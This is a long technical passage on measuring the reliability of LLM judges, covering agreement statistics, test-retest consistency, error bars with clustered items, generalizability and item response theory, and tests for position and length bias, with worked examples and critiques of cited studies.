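Dₒ is the average observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled. If disagreement is the squared difference between scores, scores of 4 and 5 have a disagreement of 1, and scores of 1 and 5 have a disagreement of 16. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing labels, so it suits panels in which different people label different items. With two raters and unordered labels, it is usually close to kappa.

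Rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ordering of the answers matches people's. Spearman's version replaces the scores with ranks and correlates those. Kendall's, in its simplest form, is the share of answer pairs that the judge and people order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways. If people score three answers 3, 4 and 5 and the judge scores them 2, 3 and 4, the rank correlation is 1, the maximum, although none of the scores match. This doesn't matter if the scores are only used to rank answers, but if the pass mark is 3, the judge fails an answer that people pass.

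In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) compares two small LLM judges with nine human raters. The judges and raters scored 300 answers from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, on a scale from 0 to 100. The Spearman correlation with the average human score was 0.26 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.30 for Qwen2.5-7B. Both judges also scored higher than the human raters, by an average of 23 points for LLaMA-3-8B and 9.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. Noisy human labels can't explain the low correlations, because the average Pearson correlation between pairs of human raters was 0.97, while the judges' Pearson correlations were 0.28 and 0.34.

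### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The broadest recent comparison is *Reliability without Validity*, in which Norman, Rivera and Hughes collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges in March and April 2026. To measure agreement, they had each judge give one verdict on each of 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench. Further runs tested repeatability and bias. Every judge used the same pairwise prompt, and the researchers switched off or limited built-in reasoning in models that have it. These choices made the judges easier to compare, but the figures may understate how well those models judge when they reason first.

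These are the results for five of the judges, with raw agreement first and kappa second:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9%, 0.51 | 96.4%, 0.84 | 95.6%, 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8%, 0.49 | 95.6%, 0.88 | 94.3%, 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1%, 0.47 | 66.4%, 0.28 | 89.2%, 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6%, 0.46 | 81.2%, 0.61 | 94.0%, 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8%, 0.38 | 69.6%, 0.37 | 90.1%, 0.80 |

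Llama 3.3 70B ranks 5th by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. (The abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but the full table of kappas shows 15.) On MT-Bench, it predicts people's votes about as well as much stronger models do, but on JudgeBench, where one answer is known to be correct, it does only 16 points better than a coin flip. Someone who chose it for its MT-Bench result would get a poor judge of mathematics.

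The ranks exaggerate the change because the eleven judges from 7th to 17th place on MT-Bench have kappas within 0.03 of each other. Llama's distance from the best judge is more informative. It is 0.05 on MT-Bench and 0.59 on JudgeBench.

### Why raw agreement and kappa differ so much

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap of 33 to 41 points between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench to chance agreement. They put chance agreement at about one third with three balanced labels (A, B and tie), and say that raw agreement of 80% to 85% then corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

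The arithmetic doesn't support this. Raw agreement of 0.85 and chance agreement of one third give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.775, a drop of only 7.5 points. For kappa to fall to 0.48, chance agreement would have to be about 0.71. That would happen if the judge and the people each gave the same label, say "A", to around 84% of the items, which is far from balanced. Balanced labels also lower chance agreement, contrary to the paper's claim that they raise it. In the example with 100 answers, chance agreement was 0.50 in the balanced set and 0.82 in the easy one.

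A better explanation is that raw agreement and kappa cover different items. Raw agreement excludes every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa probably includes them. The appendix doesn't specify this, but it lists MT-Bench as 2,391 comparisons with the labels A, B and tie, and a chance level of one third only makes sense if ties count.

Ties could easily produce a gap of this size. Suppose people call 19 of every 100 comparisons a tie and the judge never does. If the judge matches people on 85% of the other 81, it agrees with them on about 69 of the 100. If A and B are equally common, chance agreement is about 0.41 and kappa is 0.48.

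Other evidence fits this explanation. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 struggled to recognize ties, declaring them on only 4.25% of single-turn questions. In the original MT-Bench study, counting ties lowered GPT-4's agreement with people to 66%, which is a kappa of 0.49 if chance agreement is one third. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap is about 10 points, close to the 9 that correcting for chance would produce.

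If both figures on MT-Bench covered only comparisons where people preferred one answer, chance agreement would be about one half and kappa about 0.70. Correcting for chance would account for 15 points of the gap. The rest comes from counting ties, which suggests that judges often pick a winner when people see a tie. This is a serious fault when the models are closely matched, but it matters much less when one is clearly better. Norman and colleagues' advice to report kappa next to raw agreement is still good, provided both cover the same items.

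### Comparing the judge with a person

Human raters did no better than a kappa of 0.48 on the same benchmark. Their 63% agreement with each other in the original study, with ties counted, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.44 if chance agreement is one third. The 21 judges range from 0.38 to 0.51. This comparison is rough because the two studies didn't judge exactly the same pairs of answers, but it suggests that the judges have similar kappas on MT-Bench because disagreement among the human voters limits how closely any judge can match their votes.

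Human agreement and judge agreement have to be measured on the same items to be comparable. In the study that introduced *Chatbot Arena* (2024), two experts judged 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. They agreed with each other 79.4% of the time for one weaker model and 89.8% for the other. A judge with 85% agreement would be above the first human figure but below the second.

When an LLM judge disagrees with human raters, the judge is also not always clearly wrong. When raters in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgment. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. They may have noticed something they had missed, or a confident explanation may have persuaded them, and we can't tell which from these figures.

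Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison into a formal test of whether a judge can replace a human rater. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items, and it works like this:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, check whether the judge or that person is closer to the remaining people. For pass or fail labels, "closer" means matching more of them.
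2. Count the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. Equal closeness counts for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the judge being cheaper.
4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

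Suppose three experts label an answer pass, pass and fail, and the judge says pass. If the expert who said fail is left out, the judge matches both of the remaining two and that expert matches neither, so the judge is closer. If one of the experts who said pass is left out, the judge and that expert each match one of the remaining two, so the item counts for both.

Calderon and colleagues suggest setting ε, the margin by which a judge may trail a human annotator, to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The choice can change the result. Suppose that, over 100 items, the judge is at least as close as an expert to the other annotators' labels on 80, and the expert is at least as close as the judge on 85. With ε = 0.2, the five-point deficit is significantly smaller than the 20 points allowed (t = −2.5), so the judge wins. With ε = 0.1, the same data give t = −0.8,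 and the judge doesn't win. In their experiments, almost every judge passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost every judge failed when it was below 0.05. Researchers should therefore fix ε before they see the results.

Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were tested on ten datasets. At least one model passed with some form of prompt on every dataset except MT-Bench. That dataset had only 120 items and about two human labels on each, and a judge can fail simply because there is too little data, so the failures there are weaker evidence against the judges than they seem.

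A judge that gives every item the same score can also pass if that score is common enough. In SummEval, the majority score for a summary's consistency with its source article was 5 out of 5 on 89% of items. A judge that always answered 5 would tie with the human annotators nearly every time, and Calderon and colleagues say it would pass their test. They suggest giving more weight to items with rarer labels so that the common label doesn't decide the result.

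The test requires the same people to label all the items, or at least a large number of them. The newer AltRA-Test drops this requirement, which 11 of its 20 datasets could not have met. Omar and colleagues checked the AltRA-Test on pictures whose correct labels are known. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

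Their results with 2026 models also vary greatly by task. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the test on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one type of prompt. Every judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a set called Loneliness, where human agreement was 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha. Replacing one of the three human labels with the best judge's label lowered alpha to 0.61. A pass on one task is therefore little reason to skip the test on another.

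### How precise an agreement figure is

The usual formula for the margin of error assumes that items are independent, but in judge evaluations they often aren't. MT-Bench's 2,391 comparisons come from only 80 questions, and a judge that can't solve one of the mathematics questions may misjudge most of the roughly 30 comparisons based on it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error for this situation. Score each item 1 if the judge agrees with the label and 0 if it doesn't, and call the overall average s̄. With a minor simplification, the formula is

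SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² )

The inner sum adds up the deviations from the average within one question, c. If the judge does unusually well or badly on a whole question, its deviations have the same sign, and squaring their sum makes the error larger. If the deviations are unrelated, they mostly cancel.

Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts on each of 30 questions, agreeing with all ten reference labels on half of the questions and with six of ten on the others. Overall agreement is 80%, or an average of eight labels per question, so each question deviates from the average by +2 or −2, and each squared deviation is 4. The standard error is √(30 × 4) / 300 = 0.0365, which gives a margin of ±7.2 percentage points. The ordinary formula, which treats the verdicts as independent, gives ±4.5. The 300 verdicts contain about as much information as 120 independent ones.

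On three benchmarks of model performance, Miller found that grouping made the standard error between 1.1 and 3 times as large. The factor was 1.9 for one of them, a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages. If the same factor applied to MT-Bench, the margin for 65% agreement would grow from ±1.9 points to ±3.6, or about ±0.05 in kappa, which is roughly the gap between the judge in 1st place and Llama in 5th. Norman and colleagues report no intervals because their figures cover the whole of each benchmark, but anyone choosing a judge for other questions needs intervals.

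A comparison between two judges that scored the same items should be paired. It subtracts one judge's 0 or 1 from the other's on each item and applies the same formula to the differences. The effects of item difficulty that both judges share then cancel out, so the margin on the difference is usually smaller than the separate margins suggest.

Kappa, alpha and rank correlations aren't averages of item scores, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly, but the bootstrap does. For MT-Bench, one would draw 80 questions at random with replacement, keep all the verdicts on each, compute kappa, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. The software library *evalci* (2026) can resample whole groups this way. Drawing single items instead makes the interval too narrow when verdicts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Tiwari resampled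 300 answers individually, although they came from 100 questions with three answers each, so the published interval for Qwen2.5-7B's Pearson correlation, 0.18 to 0.49, is probably somewhat too narrow.

These methods need a reasonable number of groups, and 30 is not many. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the normal approximation behind such margins with fewer than a few hundred data points. In one of the validation sets in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, raters initially agreed on 49 of 50 items. The normal approximation gives an interval of 94% to 102%, but agreement can't exceed 100%. The Wilson score interval, a standard alternative for small samples, runs from 90% to just under 100%, but it also assumes that items are independent. For small sets with grouped questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* uses a Bayesian model that gives each group its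 own success rate.

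## Measuring whether a judge repeats its own verdicts

Agreement figures are usually calculated from one verdict per item. If the judge would give a different verdict when asked again, some of that agreement is luck. Test-retest reliability is a judge's agreement with itself when it judges the same items a second time. Measuring it takes no reference labels, so it is one of the simplest checks to run on a judge, but the result is easy to misread.

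### Sources of variation and how to measure them

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, a judge that gives "pass" a probability of 70% and "fail" 30% will answer "fail" in about three runs out of ten. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely word, so the same judge will always answer "pass".

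Most researchers send requests to the judge through a provider's endpoint, a web address, and the provider may change the model or software behind it. Even without such a change, the server processes many users' requests in batches. The size of a batch can alter the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding, and a tiny rounding difference is enough to change a close verdict.

A judge's verdicts can also vary with the prompt's wording and with how the prompt maps labels to meanings, such as whether the letter A stands for "correct" or "incorrect".

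| Source | What to change between runs | What to hold fixed | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Nothing | The whole request, at the benchmark's temperature | Disagreement between runs, less what remains at temperature 0 |
| Endpoint | The time of the request | The whole request, at temperature 0 | Runs on the same day, then runs on different days |
| Wording | The phrasing of the instructions | Items, answers and labels | Disagreement between wordings and between repeats of one wording |
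| Label mapping | Which label means "correct" | Everything else | Verdicts after translating the labels back |

The order of the answers has to stay fixed in all these tests, because changing it is a separate test for position bias. The wording test needs repeats because each new wording also requires a new run, and some verdicts would have changed on a new run anyway.

Researchers can also unknowingly run a judge at a nonzero temperature. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that the open-source safety-testing software of Japan's AI Safety Institute called its judge without specifying a temperature. The provider applied its default of 1.0, and borderline items switched between pass and fail in identical runs.

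### What repetition can repair

Taking the majority verdict over repeated runs makes the judge's most common verdict more likely to be the final one, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a judge gives the right verdict on an item 80% of the time and the runs are independent. With three runs, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. On an item where the judge is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 21.6% of the time with three runs and 7.8% of the time with eleven.

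An accuracy of 80% over a whole benchmark doesn't guarantee that voting will improve the score. If a judge gets the same 20 of 100 items wrong on every run, any number of votes still scores 80%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* therefore measures the correlation between errors as well as the gain from a jury of verdicts.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) provides data for checking how much of the error is random. The study ran three judges three times each with the same prompt and settings. On SummaC, the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its article. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha across the runs, followed by balanced accuracy. The last column gives a rough estimate of what the vote would score if the judge were equally likely to err on every item and its errors were independent.

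| Judge | Alpha | One run | No sampling | Majority of three | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% | 89.0% |

Qwen3-32B gained 1.2 points from voting, while independent errors would have allowed 9.6. Most of its errors must have recurred from run to run.

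Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling hurts accuracy, but the evidence is thin. Compared with a single sampled run, the losses are 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than one standard deviation between runs. The loss is larger compared with the vote. This may be because a judge often reasons before it answers, and without sampling it follows a single line of reasoning, which may not lead to the verdict that most lines would reach.

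Repeatability also depends on the task. On 761 comparisons from MT-Bench, the three judges' alphas fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, and even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. On SummEval, all three judges repeated their fluency scores poorly.

### Fifty runs of the same comparison

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used fewer items and many more runs. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each at temperature 1. A pair's flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The mean flip rate was 13.3% for one judge and 13.9% for the other, but the medians were 4% and 6%. Between a quarter and a third of the pairs never flipped, while 28% had flip rates above 20%.

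With two possible verdicts and a flip rate of 14%, two runs disagree 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24% of the time, because either run can give the less common verdict. Yagubyan takes the average to mean that about one in seven verdicts would change on a second run, which understates the problem.

At temperature 0, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the endpoint, but the experiment can't establish this. The main test shuffled the order of the answers between runs, and if the temperature test did too, position bias could also explain the flips. One pair still had a flip rate of 50% at temperature 0, about the rate expected if the judge always chose the answer in the same position.

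Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, with 20 runs per wording in each case. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since two sets of 20 runs with the same wording may also have different majorities when a pair is close.

Yagubyan also calculated how many runs a vote needs for a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from all 50 runs. The average was 11, but for the less stable half of the pairs even 50 were not enough. A verdict that matches this majority can still be wrong. For a benchmark, it would be sensible to run every item a few times and spend the remaining budget on the items where the verdicts differ.

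### The same request on another day

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, set out to test whether a judge can predict from partial working if a solution will be correct. They preregistered the study, fixing the pass marks for their judge, a Qwen model, before collecting data. The judge failed, and the study became an audit of the judge's stability.

In one test, the judge estimated the probability that each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem was correct, then repeated the estimates in the same session. The median rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.400, below the required 0.90, although the median change in the probabilities was only 0.007. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, and the median gap between the two closest estimates was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so almost any noise would reorder them. The low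 correlation is therefore mostly a result of the test set, as Zhu and Zhang acknowledge. Judges may be much more consistent when comparing clearly different answers.

In another test, Zhu and Zhang had the judge rank ten candidates in each of 100 requests, then resent the identical requests at least 24 hours later. Only 78 of the 100 rankings came back identical, short of the required 99, although all the information they recorded about the model and the responses was unchanged. The top candidate stayed the same in 95 of the 100 rankings, and 98.6% of candidate pairs kept their order. The judge was therefore fairly stable for picking the best candidate, but not for producing a full ranking.

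Zhu and Zhang tested whether overnight changes at the provider caused a judge's verdicts to vary by sending the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. Median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days, so waiting made no measurable difference. A repeat over five more days gave 81.5% and 81.0%. Verdicts from three other providers' models also varied between runs, and median same-day agreement across all four ranged from 74% to 88%.

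Running a judge on one's own server only partly fixed the inconsistency. With software designed to make results independent of batch size, 98.7% of well-formed rankings matched when the server was quiet, but only 89.3% matched when it was also handling eight other streams of requests. Heavy load can therefore produce about as much variation as the commercial endpoints showed, though this doesn't prove that load caused the variation in those endpoints.

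Averaging several rankings would reduce the problem. In Zhu and Zhang's simulation, two separate averages of five rankings matched exactly 98% of the time.

### When the labels change meaning

In an earlier version of the test, the judge answered with the letter A or B, and a script recorded the probability of the letter that stood for "correct". Zhu and Zhang then swapped the meanings of the letters. The median rank correlation between the rankings before and after the swap was −0.632, so the swap tended to reverse the ranking, even though the probabilities changed by a median of only 0.023.

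This can happen when the judge's preference for a letter varies from one candidate to another. With each probability p expressed as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the script records s + b under one mapping and s − b under the other, where s is the judge's real assessment of a candidate and b is its preference for one letter. If b were the same for every candidate, both mappings would rank the candidates by s. But the median b was +0.53 for correct solutions and −0.25 for incorrect ones.

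Suppose three candidates have s values of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and b values of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The first mapping (s + b) gives 2.5, 2.1 and 1.7, and the second (s − b) gives 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7, reversing the order. Averaging the two recovers the s values, and Zhu and Zhang adopted this fix in their next version. Another comparison of the two mappings in the audit gave a correlation of +0.211, so the order did not always reverse. But a researcher who had used only one mapping would not have seen the problem.

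### Consistent and wrong

If two runs give different pass or fail verdicts on an item, one of them must be wrong. So if two runs disagree on 20% of items, the judge's average error rate is at least 10%. High agreement does not show that the error rate is low, because two identical verdicts may both be wrong.

In the comparison of 21 judges described earlier, Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of a maximum of 1. It also had a position-bias score of 0.192, where 0 means no bias, so the verdicts it repeated depended partly on which answer came first. A judge that always picks the first answer has perfect test-retest reliability if the order stays fixed, but it is right only half the time if the better answer is equally likely to be in either position.

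Setting the temperature to 0 can also greatly increase test-retest reliability without making the judge better at telling good answers from bad ones.

### Dividing up the variation

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, measures several sources of variation in one experiment. Suppose several models answer the same questions, and a judge scores every answer under several wordings of its prompt. The scores will vary because some models are better, because some questions suit particular models, because some wordings favour particular models, and because of leftover noise. The method estimates a separate variance for each, called a variance component. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, gives a formula for the share of the variation in average scores that reflects real differences between models:

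G = M / (M + Q/q + W/w + R/(q × w))

M is the variance between models, Q is the variance from questions that favour particular models, W is the variance from wordings that favour particular models, and R is the remaining variance. The benchmark uses q questions and w wordings.

Suppose M = 4, Q = 60, W = 1 and R = 40, and the budget allows 400 verdicts per model. Using 400 questions and one wording gives G = 4 / (4 + 0.15 + 1 + 0.1) = 0.76. Using 100 questions and four wordings gives G = 4 / (4 + 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.1) = 0.81. The second design is better even though Q is much larger than W, because extra questions don't reduce the effect of the wording.

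The experiment can only measure the effects of things it varies. With one wording, it can't measure W, and with one run per combination, it can't separate random noise from real effects specific to that combination. A wording that lowers every model's score by five points leaves G unchanged, which is fine for a ranking but not for a benchmark with a pass mark. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that this calculation doesn't count a bias as error if it persists across all the conditions.

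G also depends on how much the things being scored differ. In Yagubyan's experiment, the judges also scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10, and 45% of the variance came from differences between runs. The share was this high because nearly all the answers were good, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4, so their scores differed little. The variance between runs was only 0.36, which is a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If the answers had differed in quality with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would have made up 8% of the variance (0.36 / 4.36).

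### Treating each prompt as an exam question

Item response theory estimates pupils' abilities and the properties of exam questions together from a table of results. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, put the text being judged in the pupil's place and each version of the judge's prompt in the question's place. Every text has one hidden quality, θ, and each prompt version has its own slope, α, and its own threshold, βₖ, for each score k:

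P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Suppose α = 2 and a text has quality θ = 1. If the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5, the text gets at least a 4 with probability 0.73. If a reworded prompt moves the threshold to 1, that probability falls to 0.50. The model can therefore represent the change as an effect of the prompt, without changing θ.

Choi and colleagues tested seven judges at temperature 0, using an original prompt and three versions of it with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They calculated two figures for each criterion. Prompt consistency measures how much the prompt version changes the spread of estimated quality among texts with the same score, and a value of 0.10 or less passes. Marginal reliability is the share of variance in estimated quality that is not estimation error, and it should be at least 0.7.

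No judge passed on every criterion. GPT-4o passed when judging the relevance of summaries, with values of 0.05 and 0.92, but failed when judging their coherence because its prompt consistency was 0.29. Judges of images were particularly sensitive to the prompt's wording, with values from 0.16 to 1.32.

The prompt-consistency figure can miss a uniform shift in scores. If a new wording raised every score by one point, texts that shared a score would still share one, so the figure would barely change. The thresholds would show the shift, so they are worth checking for anyone using a pass mark.

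A more serious problem in interpreting marginal reliability is that its value can depend on the rating scale as well as the model. When GPT-4o scored the naturalness of dialogue, its marginal reliability was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale. Choi and colleagues write that a judge with a low value "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge", but the same model produced both values, so the low one can't have been a fundamental limit.

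### An error-free judge with a reliability of 0.52

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026; not the Zhu of the endpoint audit) makes a broader version of this objection. Zhu built 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten points the answer might contain. Zhu chose which points to include, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked each point as present or absent, and 180 answers produced usable verdicts.

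The experiment tests KR-20, a coefficient of internal consistency that needs only one run and no labels:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

K is the number of checklist points, pⱼ is the share of answers marked as containing point j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. If the points are unrelated, s² roughly equals the sum in the numerator and the coefficient is near 0. It rises when answers that contain one point tend to contain the others.

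KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free labels. Since a judge that made no mistakes would also have scored 0.52, this mediocre value doesn't show that the judge was unreliable. The judge was wrong on 4.72% of verdicts. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

The near-perfect match is partly a coincidence. When Zhu added the same rates of error to the correct labels at random, KR-20 averaged 0.470. The real judge's errors clustered within answers, which raised the coefficient again. The 13 questions left in the analysis are also too few to rule out a difference of 0.05. The simulations are stronger evidence, because KR-20 moved from 0.01 to 0.68 when the judge's error rate stayed at 4.72% and only the variation in answer quality changed.

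This objection applies only partly to the item response approach. Choi and colleagues vary the prompt, so their model can detect its effects, whereas KR-20 has no term for the judge or the prompt. Zhu's criticism does apply to marginal reliability, which still depends on the texts. Zhu advises calculating any such coefficient on the correct labels as well, where they exist, and reporting the two together.

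| Statistic | What it can attribute to the judge | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between identical runs | Random variation in the judge and its endpoint together | Errors that recur on every run |
| Agreement between wordings or label mappings | Sensitivity to that change, once repeats show the noise | Errors common to all the versions |
| Variance components | The size of each source that the experiment varied | Anything the experiment held fixed |
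| Item response thresholds and slopes | How each prompt version changes the scoring | Whether the scores are correct |
| G and marginal reliability | Nothing without knowing how much the texts or models differ | A general level of ability as a judge |
| KR-20 | Nothing by itself | Accuracy or repeatability |
| False-accept and false-reject rates | Errors against the labels, and their direction | Whether the errors are random, unless there are repeats |

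### Finding the unstable items

An average doesn't show which verdicts to distrust. One way to find them is to look for cycles, in which a judge prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the summaries have a consistent order of quality, at least one of those verdicts must be wrong. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested four judges on SummEval and found cycles in 33% to 67% of documents, although average violation rates were only 0.8% to 4.1%.

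The two ranges are compatible because each document offers many chances for a cycle. Ten summaries of an article form 120 groups of three, so a rate of 1% would produce about one cycle per article. Cycles help researchers choose which comparisons to rerun or give to a person, and finding them requires no labels. But their absence is weak evidence of quality, because a judge that always prefers the longer summary never produces a cycle.

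Conformal prediction uses items that people have already scored to turn a judge's single score into a set of plausible scores. Suppose there are 99 such items and the set should contain the human score at least 90% of the time. The method sorts the differences between the judge's scores and the human scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. If that difference is 1, a score of 4 from the judge becomes the set {3, 4, 5}. The guarantee holds on average across new items of the same kind, not for each item.

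On SummEval's five-point scale, the average set contained about 3.0 scores for relevance, 3.9 for coherence and 4.9 for fluency and consistency, so the sets for the last two criteria excluded almost no scores. Gupta and Kumar propose using the width of the set to identify difficult documents. Across all the judges and criteria, width had a correlation of 0.576 with the judge's error.

The method as *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* defines it is not well suited to finding unstable items within a criterion. It uses one margin for all the items in a calibration set, so two items with the same score always get score sets of the same width, however hard the items are. With a margin of 1, every 3 becomes a set of three scores, and every 5 becomes a set of two because 5 is the top score. The sets are good at showing which criteria a judge handles badly, but disagreement between repeated runs is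 a more direct way to find unstable items.

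## Testing what changes a verdict and what fails to

Tests of agreement and repeatability use unedited answers. To find out what a judge's verdicts depend on, researchers edit an answer and run the judge again. The verdict should change if the edit alters the quality being assessed and stay the same otherwise.

Chen and colleagues measure invariance and sensitivity separately. Invariance is the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and sensitivity is the share of meaningful edits that change it. A judge that answers "pass" to everything has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, because no edit changes its verdict. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse scores. Averaging the two figures gives each judge 0.5, which looks respectable even though neither judge evaluates anything, so a report on a judge needs both figures.

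Whether an edit should change a verdict depends on the criterion. Rewriting a casual answer in formal English shouldn't affect a verdict on its accuracy, but it should affect a verdict on its tone. A small edit can also matter more than a large one. Changing "some" to "all" can make a true claim false, while paraphrasing a whole paragraph may leave its accuracy unchanged.

### Swapping the order of the answers

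In pairwise comparison, the simplest harmless edit is to swap the two answers. The judge compares answers X and Y twice, once with X first and once with Y first. A script translates "first" and "second" back into X and Y and compares the verdicts. The order made no difference if the judge picked X both times, but if it picked the first answer both times, its verdicts conflict because it chose X once and Y once.

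*Reliability without Validity* compares 21 judges and reports two figures from this test. The flip rate is the share of pairs that get different verdicts in the two orders. The position-bias score is the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that favor the answer shown first. The position-bias score ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model in the same family as Pro, scored 0.125.

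| Judge | Position-bias score, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

A judge can have a low score even when order changes many of its verdicts. If it picks whichever answer comes first in 10 of 100 pairs and whichever comes second in another 10, these cancel out and the score is 0, although order decided 20 pairs. Minimax M2.7 may be an example, with a score of 0.020 and a flip rate of 18.1%. Some of its flips are probably ordinary noise, because it also had the lowest test-retest reliability on MT-Bench (0.888). Running each order several times would separate noise from the effect of order.

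The scores also don't fit the flip rates. If there are no ties, every pair that doesn't flip gives one win to each position, so the score can be at most half the flip rate. Qwen's score of 0.192 would then require a flip rate of at least 38.4%, about twice the reported figure. Nine of the 17 judges with both figures exceed this limit. One possible reason is that a tie counts as a comparison the first answer didn't win, which would give a judge that declares many ties a high score even if it favours neither position. The flip rate is easier to interpret and seems the better figure to rely on.

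The order of the answers seems to matter most when a judge can't tell which one is right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identify the correct answer in about 96% of JudgeBench pairs and change their verdict on about 2% when the answers are swapped. GPT-4o-mini is right on 68% and changes its verdict on 38%. In a more extreme case, reported in *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments on swapped pairs.

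### Padding and reformatting

A padding test starts with an answer and a longer version that contains the same information. The judge can compare the two directly, and it should have no preference. Alternatively, the researcher can pad the answer that lost an earlier comparison and check whether it now wins. A good test also includes shortened versions, because some judges may prefer brevity. It also reruns the unedited pairs to measure how often the verdict changes without any edit.

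Soumik, in *Judging the Judges* (2026), ran such a test on five judges, using a measure on which positive values mean a preference for longer answers. Llama and two Gemini models scored between +0.24 and +0.44, GPT-4o scored −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. As a control, Soumik also cut answers short, and the judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. Soumik concludes that the judges weren't reacting to length alone. That follows for Claude, which usually picked the complete answer despite its slight preference for shorter ones. But Llama and the Gemini models could have passed the control on length alone, because the complete answer was always the longer one.

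Padding that adds nothing is also hard to write. In a first batch of 46 items from Chen and colleagues, the language model that made the edits had inserted phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim that is not in the evidence. The human annotators decided that one version claimed more than the other in 67% of the items. After a filter removed such phrases, the share fell to 11%. The annotators still disagreed about added detail, so the final test has no edits that add length. A judge that prefers the longer version in a padding test may therefore be responding partly to content.

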